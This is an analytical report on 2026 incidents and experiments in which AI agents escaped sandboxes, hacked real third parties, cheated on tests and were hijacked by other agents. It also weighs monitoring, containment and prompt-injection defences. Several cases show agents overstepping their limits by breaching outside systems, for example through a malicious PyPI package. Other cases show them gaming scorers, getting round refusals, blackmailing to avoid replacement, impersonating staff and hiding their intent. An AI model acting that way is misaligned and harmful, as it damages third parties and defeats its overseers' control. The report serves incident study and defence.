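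The message board also changed the agents' goals. OpenAI describes agents that stopped their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group. One agent paused after reasoning that its instructions covered the test program, not an outside company, and that it should avoid unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection because text in the agent's environment acted as an instruction, but the text came from another of OpenAI's own agents.

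In the invoice example, a notice returned by a vendor could change how the agent pursued its goal. In this incident, the returned text came from hundreds of agents, and one agent's discovery became available to all. For example, one agent found the 14 credentials on 10 July, and others could use them the next day.

### Solutions or the scorer

Both investigations describe agents that tried to score well on the test by means OpenAI hadn't intended, which makes this a case of reward hacking. The investigations differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Both rely on the agents' written reasoning and messages as evidence of motive, which may not fully explain why the agents acted as they did.

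Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the published ExploitGym paper led them to expect the scorer to also check whether they had used the permitted vulnerability. Many were already confident that their task had no proper solution. An answer key would have helped them little, but another group's test records might have shown what the scorer accepted.

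OpenAI concedes much of this. It reports that agents were often still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag because of their reasoning about the scorer. It also found that the agents were wrong about the test. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the break-in gained them nothing and they could have submitted the flag at once for full marks.

OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier steps better. The agent that took over the application on Modal was looking for ExploitGym solutions, and on 8 July agents were asking one another for public material about the tests. Some may have started by searching for answers and later turned to the scorer. The evidence favours Wijk and colleagues' explanation for the attack itself.

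An agent's goal affects what a test designer should protect. If agents are looking for solutions, the designer can keep answer keys off any site they might reach, but if they are trying to learn how the scorer works, any place that holds records of past tests becomes a target. Explaining the scoring honestly might have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it would also have encouraged agents to submit the flag they had worked out, which would have spoiled the test.

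Neither account settles the question. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the dates they could examine. The seven questions the two sides agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. Nearly all the investigators' records come from 7 to 13 July, and they estimate that these cover a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board that week. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI had wider access to the records, including those from training, but it was investigating itself.

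### Whether any boundary would have held

The incident has made an old objection to enforcing security outside the model more pressing. The objection, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes to the cryptographer Matthew Green, is that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit a weakness in whatever is meant to confine it. If so, even carefully built controls that confine today's models would fail against later ones.

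Between 26 June and 13 July, the agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. They got past the rebuilt service within two days. One agent took over the machine running its sandbox, and a second did the same independently a few hours later.

The systems researchers reply that the boundary had gaps. OpenAI blocked direct connections to the internet, but Artifactory could make requests on the agents' behalf, so mediation was incomplete. Artifactory's shared storage let information flow between runs that OpenAI meant to isolate. Agents also used their permission to fetch packages to contact almost any website, which violated least privilege. In the researchers' view, these failures show that this containment was badly incomplete but do not establish that containment cannot work.

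An episode on the night of 9 July gives their reply some support. The second agent to take control of the machine beneath its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it even though the sandbox had failed. The agent got out through Artifactory, bypassing those controls.

However, investigators can find a missing check after almost any escape, and OpenAI already had little reason to think this boundary was complete. Responders had known since 27 June that agents were using Artifactory to move around the network, but OpenAI kept Artifactory in place. The July escape is therefore weak evidence that agents could defeat a boundary that had no such route.

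The unknown flaws are more troubling for the systems researchers. OpenAI's isolation depended on Artifactory behaving correctly, which in effect made a large commercial product part of the trusted computing base. The researchers accept that containment is hard to build and check when it relies on large general-purpose services, and that it must still let agents do useful work. Removing the package service would have closed the route, but then the agents couldn't have installed the software they needed. The incident doesn't settle whether engineers can build a replacement that is small enough to check and still useful.

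### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym from running and removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it later moved the model's saved copies into restricted storage. Its longer-term plan covers agents' goals, tools and infrastructure, as well as the people who respond to alerts.

For the infrastructure, OpenAI requires high-risk runs to use sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider group of machines. It also bars these runs from indirect internet access, the weakness that Artifactory exposed, though some may still use a controlled service that stores copies of web pages. OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace supporting services that agents can still reach.

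The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three controls has a 10% chance of failing against a capable agent. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If all three rely on the same service, a single flaw in it could defeat them together, and the chance could be as high as one in ten. Before July, Artifactory was a common weakness of this sort, since the same service could undermine both the separation between agents and the block on internet access.

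To address the objective, OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour more consistently in training, train agents to resist messages from unverified channels, and set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. It will also train models to be more honest about possible failures. The technical report's plan does not mention removing impossible tasks or letting agents report one and stop, which seems surprising given the figures on unsolved tasks.

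OpenAI is also extending its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

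That claim is about detection, and detection alone didn't help in June, when an alert reached staff two weeks before the breach but the test continued. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change, because runs no longer continue while staff decide how serious a problem is. OpenAI is still developing some of the tools for stopping tests quickly across the company.

### A rare confluence

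OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it lists are impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Most agents never joined the board, which is consistent with this view. Because production safeguards were missing, the incident is also a poor guide to how often OpenAI's ordinary products would behave this way.

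But the three conditions were connected. A persistent model kept running while its task was unsolved, and the longer it ran, the more likely it was to find the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate, so two of the conditions resulted partly from its own choices. In the same environment, agents built a message board and gained forbidden internet access in May and again in July.

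Something can also be rare for each agent and likely for a whole experiment. Suppose that an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. If 20,000 agents run independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

These numbers are invented, but one agent really was enough to start the board, and hundreds of others joined once they found it. OpenAI's description may be right about a single run, but that is little reassurance for a company that launches tens of thousands of runs at once. Wijk and colleagues also point to reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents.

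## Other incidents in which no attacker directed the agent

OpenAI's 21 July 2026 disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar, and it found that they had. By mid-November, further cases had come to light at other AI companies, at a testing firm and in companies' everyday work. No outsider directed these agents, though in several cases the agent's assigned task was to hack into something.

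### Anthropic's hacking tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. A seventh run, from January, was not found until August because the first search had missed a set of records. Irregular, a contractor that builds hacking tests for AI laboratories, built the exercise in every case.

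Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a flag. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. They also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, which shared its name with a real web domain. It found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later account, it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but it continued the attack.

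Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. It worked hard to open the account it needed, and even looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

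An unreleased research model couldn't reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic has said little about the January case, except that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it couldn't abort its task.

In the three cases from the July report, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. Even so, the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April.

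Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also suggested in July that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had said which systems were in scope. If both claims are right, changing either the infrastructure or the objective would have been enough to prevent the incidents, much as in the invoice example. The claim about instructions is less certain. In simulated exercises Anthropic built later, some of which could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to attack outsiders or leave its sandbox.

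### Anthropic's revised explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. It said Claude had attacked real systems because the model believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in a reassessment published on 9 September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

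The Mythos 5 run is an example of biased reasoning. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether the stated belief caused the behaviour by restarting the models from points within the original runs and changing the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention real harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and went ahead much less often. The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop, which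 Anthropic had cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism, may have been luck.

In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so these rates may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

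The rates do help to interpret the much lower figure from Anthropic's records. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But if a model attacks 80% of the time when a test goes wrong in this way, it would take only seven or eight such faulty runs to produce six attacks:

6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5

At 30%, it would take 20. The overall rate may therefore be low because the circumstances rarely arose, in which case it is weak evidence of how safely the models behaved when they did.

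Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this sort of behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A check that relies on the agent's own account of its situation can repeat the agent's mistakes.

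### Irregular's other clients

Irregular's test networks affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a case that OpenAI disclosed in August. A configuration error had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and the name of the fictional target matched a real domain. The model broke into the real website and operated it using credentials it found there. This is so similar to the Opus 4.7 case that the two companies may have been running the same exercise.

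*This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) names Meta, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, in connection with the faulty networks. It criticises Irregular for not revealing how serious the problem was, and reports that critics have called Irregular's account of the damage "marketing spin". Irregular has paused the tests in question, notified the affected parties and started writing a paper on how to contain hacking tests.

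### Gemini agents with an impossible task

In a case from October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a task with no solution to see what they would do. The case did not involve Irregular or a hacking exercise. Trajectory Labs asked the agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. It repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report on the case, nobody told the agents to hack anything or impersonate anyone.

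On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and restricted test records. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy service and a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. Over three hours, the agents sent the decoy 36,411 requests and wrote 487 messages, in some of which they posed as Epoch employees. They tried more than 200 times to reach the restricted records.

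Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site. Some agents recognised that it was a copy and reconnected to the real site. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish account, adds that the agents created a shared noticeboard to exchange methods, as OpenAI's agents had done. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. GeekWeek reports that the safeguards built into the model's interface were switched on. If so, the usual explanation, that a laboratory had deliberately removed the safeguards, doesn't apply. However, few employers would tell an agent never to give up on an impossible task, so the case shows what an extreme objective can produce but is much weaker evidence of how agents behave under ordinary instructions.

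It resembles the earlier incidents in one respect. In each case, the agent had an objective it could not achieve by the intended route, a working connection to somewhere else, and no accepted way to report failure and stop, or at least none that it used. OpenAI's agents had tasks that no model had solved, Opus 4.7 and the research model couldn't reach their targets, and the early Opus 4.6 couldn't abort its run.

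### Mistakes at work

gentic.news reports that a Meta employee asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a forum, and the agent posted advice there without approval. This led to a security incident that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. The same outlet links several serious outages of Amazon's retail website to an engineer who acted on inaccurate information, in an incident it attributes to an AI agent. These are brief accounts from a single outlet, so they are weaker evidence than the laboratories' own reports.

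They are still useful because they resemble the unwanted subscription renewal more than any of the hacking tests do. They also suggest a route to harm that a list of the agent's tools would miss. An agent that can only write text may have no permission to change a production system, but it can still cause harm through an engineer who has that permission and trusts its advice.

The details of another case involving OpenAI are less clear. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites.

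| Case | Assigned goal | Tool or access used | Infrastructure fault | Harm | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Capture a flag from a fictional company | Internet connection | Test not isolated; target shared a real company's name | Stolen credentials, access to production data, deleted records | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Capture a flag | Internet connection; an account on PyPI | Test not isolated | Malicious code ran on 15 systems; one company's infrastructure breached | Anthropic |
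| Anthropic's research model | Capture a flag | Internet connection; network scanning | Test not isolated | One company's application breached | Anthropic |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Capture a flag | Internet connection; details unclear | Test not isolated | Third parties' systems breached; extent unclear | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Attack a fictional target | Internet connection; credentials found on the site | Test not isolated; target shared a real domain's name | Real website breached and operated | OpenAI |
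| Gemini agents (model unconfirmed) | Obtain answers that didn't exist | Web requests; messages to staff | Agents could still reach the live site from a local test | Heavy probing, impersonation of staff | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI |
| Meta's internal agent | Analyse a forum question | Posting to the forum | No approval step stopped the post | Sensitive data exposed to employees for nearly two hours | gentic.news |
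| Amazon's retail site | Unclear | An engineer acted on the information | Unclear | Several serious outages | gentic.news |
| OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Wiki and other sites taken over | Reuters |

### Whether a conventional program would have done the same

Two employees of security companies think these incidents support the inherited-risk view, that agents mostly expose old mistakes. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after Anthropic's first disclosure, argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by a manager at Forescout, points out that the instructions described one boundary while the technology enforced another. Security teams have seen the same mismatch for decades, for instance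 when a firewall rule blocks one connection and somebody forgets about a second.

Comparing the agent with an ordinary program that had the same access is one way to test this view. An automated scanner given the fictional company's domain name might well have attacked the real company, as Opus 4.7 did. The open connection and the careless choice of name would have been enough to cause that, and both kinds of mistake predate AI agents.

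The Mythos 5 case fits the inherited-risk view less well. When it couldn't reach the target, Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number, opened an email account and published software under a new identity, whereas a scanner would have reported the failure and stopped. The harm required both the open connection and a model that kept inventing ways to use it. The difference between 80% for Mythos 5 and 30% for newer models in the same simulated exercise also suggests that training matters, even where the infrastructure has the same fault.

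McKerchar wrote before Anthropic's September reassessment, when the company still described the incidents as an operational failure. The reassessment weakens the claim that there was little to learn about the model, but it doesn't refute his practical advice, since isolating the test would still have prevented the incidents. That advice would not have been easy to follow in the Meta case, because the agent was presumably supposed to be able to post to the forum.

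### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a larger collection that gives a better idea of what agents do outside hacking tests. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, including sandbox escapes, unauthorised gains in privileges and invented results. METR gathered the cases for a report on the risks of AI companies' internal agents, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed models and non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

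METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests of what the companies' models could do. It had found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and chose the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, which METR used a language-model agent to search. Companies in the assessment shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes most of the 24 public cases happened during real use.

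Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes with its models, supplied 21 of those 24, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. Those 21 make up nearly half of the whole collection. This could equally mean that Anthropic's models misbehave more or that the company publishes more detail. The collection can't be used to tell which, because it doesn't record how many tasks each company's agents carried out.

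METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 assigns the exact score within each tier, although seven incidents came from that model's own system card. Because overreach must be knowing, an agent that renewed a subscription after misreading its instructions would probably not qualify. The collection therefore misses many losses that a bank would count as operational risk.

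In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. This encouraging result is partly due to how the incidents were collected, since nobody would have known to report one if the agent had successfully erased the evidence.

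### What companies disclose, and what they find

Companies decide for themselves which incidents to publish. The Business Times reports that OpenAI did not disclose the takeover of the wiki until Reuters made it public. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

A company that wants to disclose every incident can also miss some. After its first search failed to find the January case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' work. Software filtered these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring to the extent that Claude can recognise such cases, but the reasoning in the Mythos 5 run had already misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

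In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. Null results like this rarely make the news, so such breaches look more common in press coverage than they are.

The number of separate cases is also smaller than it seems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in August that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Several more have followed, but all four of Anthropic's incidents and the OpenAI case in the table came from tests built by one contractor. As evidence of how often test networks leak, these five cases are closer to one failure than to five. They are more informative about how models behave after a leak, because five different models from two companies attacked real systems.

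Most of the detailed evidence also comes from tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its models were intentionally run without their cyber safeguards. The same was true in a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. The models kept their safety training. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July.

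Outside investigators could check such claims if the terms they work under allow it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review of part of the risk report it wrote in August. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the hacking incidents, Anthropic has promised METR much wider access for an initial eight weeks, including to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is a separate study of how AI is speeding up the company's research (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

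METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that formal reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industrial operations already collect data on near misses as well as accidents. For agents, the most useful near misses might be the runs in which an agent had a blocked task and an open connection but only reported the problem. Without a count of those runs, nobody can say what share of agents in that position go on to cause harm.

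## Experiments that vary the goal, the tools or the safeguards

Incidents are poor evidence of how much the goal, the tools and the infrastructure each contributed, because all three were present at once. An experiment can change one and hold the other two constant. Researchers have done this for all three, mostly in simulated companies and networks. Many of the experiments also compare two models in the same environment. Differences in the results can reflect what training taught each model to pursue or any other difference between the models.

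### Conflicting goals and a rule about asking first

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had 16 models manage email for a fictional company. Each model could read every message and send its own without approval. Its instructions gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, and emails in the inbox showed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 of 100 runs. When the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, the models almost never misbehaved, although they had the same access to email.

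An agent's goal and situation can determine whether it misuses a tool. But the scenario was contrived, since the agent had material for blackmail and few other ways to protect its goal. The model's behavior also depended on whether it thought the situation was real. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 was instructed to consider whether it was in a test, it chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

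OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to the unwanted subscription renewal. Agents worked in realistic office software for email, sales and project management. OpenAI gave them ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe route to completion. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that says when the agent must stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The results for two of the four models were:

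| Model | Confirmation policy | Any unintended outcome | Unauthorised transactions | Data sent out improperly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 18.8% | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 8.0% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 3.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 3.0% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The rate for one kind of outcome can exceed the overall rate, presumably because it covers only the tasks that offered that opportunity.

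Adding one instruction cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, a large improvement from a method OpenAI elsewhere calls weak when used alone. About one in 14 transactions was still unauthorised, though OpenAI had designed the tasks to cause mistakes. The newer model did slightly better on transactions without the instruction than the older model did with it.

The table also shows how two protections combine. If the newer model's training and the policy each removed a fixed share of unauthorised transactions, independently of the other, the rate with both would be

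38.0% × (7.4 ÷ 38.0) × (6.8 ÷ 38.0) ≈ 1.3%

The measured rate was 4.3%, about three times as high. Training and the policy therefore probably prevent many of the same mistakes, so multiplying their separate effects overestimates their combined benefit. The table gives no sample sizes, so small differences, such as 3.4% versus 3.0%, may be due to chance.

### Scores and shortcuts

An agent's objective can also be a test score, and agents often look for an easier way to get it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it had tested for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

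After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an experiment to test this temptation. It took some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test from that incident, and hid a second flag in the software around each task. Reaching the second flag took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym tasks. An agent trying only to produce a flag therefore had a practical alternative to a task it probably couldn't solve.

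At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the hidden flag in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task properly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but included no exercises built to match this test. If so, the effect of that training carried over to a new setting, which supports the case for training the model.

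Other tests in the same document limit that conclusion. When an access-denied error or similar warning blocked the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, mostly on low-stakes office tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so in 19% of runs even though it never touched a hidden flag, so a perfect score on one kind of boundary is weak evidence that a model will respect another.

### Untrusted text and the tools it can reach

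Tests of prompt injection usually vary the text an agent reads and keep its tools fixed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Just over 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts led an agent to break a policy, for example by reading data without authorisation or making an illicit payment.

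That is about one success in 30 attempts, but attackers can easily try again, and nearly all the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 tries.

Attackers do better when they adapt to a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. In the original tests, which used attacks that did not adapt to the defence, attackers' success rates were near zero for most of the defences.

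In September 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra on its internal test of instructions hidden in outside content. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. However, the attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra to resist such attacks.

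An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, gave a worse result. It used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's public competitions earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, Astra's rate would mean about a 0.6% chance of success per attempt. The true average per attempt is probably higher because some scenarios are easier to attack than others.

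Training seems to have made Astra, the newer model, considerably harder to manipulate. But competitors wrote Gray Swan's attacks months before Astra's release, so they could not tailor them to it. The comparison shows how Astra handles old attacks it may not have seen. An attacker who tailored attacks to Astra would probably succeed more often.

Untrusted text can also come from other agents, as it did on the message board in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra an ordinary browsing task in a setting with a simulated message board. Posts on the board urged them to disclose private information, approve improper access or promise future favours. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, as OpenAI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the posts' instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of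 runs and never followed the instructions.

Both models had the same opportunity in this test, and their results differed because of how they treated the text. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke the behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would obey a stranger's note in ordinary work.

### Enforcement outside the model

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that limits what injected text can do instead of training the model to ignore it. CaMeL divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted content and extracts information such as an address, but it cannot call tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy.

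If an invoice contained an instruction to renew a subscription, the second model might repeat it, but the instruction could not add a step to the plan. Text in the invoice could still change a value that the plan uses, such as the account number for a payment. The policy therefore has to block payments to an account number that came from the invoice.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of the tasks with a provable security guarantee. An undefended agent completed 84%, so the guarantee reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth.

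Rewording an attack doesn't weaken this guarantee, but CaMeL, like any monitor, can enforce only the policy it is given. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* that CaMeL and later designs give strong guarantees but depend on policies set in advance or on restricted software. One of these later designs, by Odersky and colleagues (2026), tracks what an agent's code has permission to do.

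### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks surrounding infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. To measure the effect of safeguards, OpenAI compared the simple, generic instructions it normally uses for research models with the harness and standing instructions from its products. According to the technical report on the incident, the tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the product harness and instructions.

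If the figure is right, the missing product safeguards explain much of what went wrong in July. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no number of runs with the result. The word "can" also suggests that the figure is the best result rather than the average. The report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

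The experiment changed the harness and the instructions together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The effect may have come mainly from the instructions, which would mean the agent had a better objective, or mainly from the harness, which would mean something outside the model restricted the agent's actions. Restrictions in the harness might still work after a prompt injection overrode the instructions. Two more groups, one with only the new harness and one with only the new instructions, would help separate these explanations.

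A hundredfold reduction can also leave many attacks in a test as large as July's. If half of all runs had led to an attempt on the infrastructure, the reduction would lower the rate to 0.5%, or 100 attempts in 20,000 runs.

OpenAI also replayed records of the incident through auto-review, which has a second model check an agent's actions and was not in place during the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record that OpenAI tested. A replay cannot show what the agents would have done after a refusal, but a later test in the GPT-6 Astra system card partly addresses that question. Each run began just after auto-review had refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra did not try to get round the refusal in any run.

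### Open internet at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests. Across ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations without its approval.

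| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

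AISI did not set out to test the effects of internet access or the missing classifiers, and both settings were the same in every run, so the 122 runs can't show how much either one contributed. Willison, the programmer behind the "lethal trifecta", called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the combination of the two. The five other models had the same access and made no such attacks, which suggests that the settings were not the only cause. But those models had only 44 runs in total, so their true attack rate could be as high as about 7%.

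The runs were also not fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have gone wrong partly because an earlier one had.

The instructions were also faulty in some runs, which led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to do this, but some did so even with correct instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI has since begun to build finer network access controls, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a test.

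### A network with the internet off

By December, AISI was running a harder exercise, Zero Energy, with internet access switched off. The exercise simulates the network of a small research company with strong security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The agents' only objective was to recover a secret that would give them administrative control of the research systems. They started with network access but no login details.

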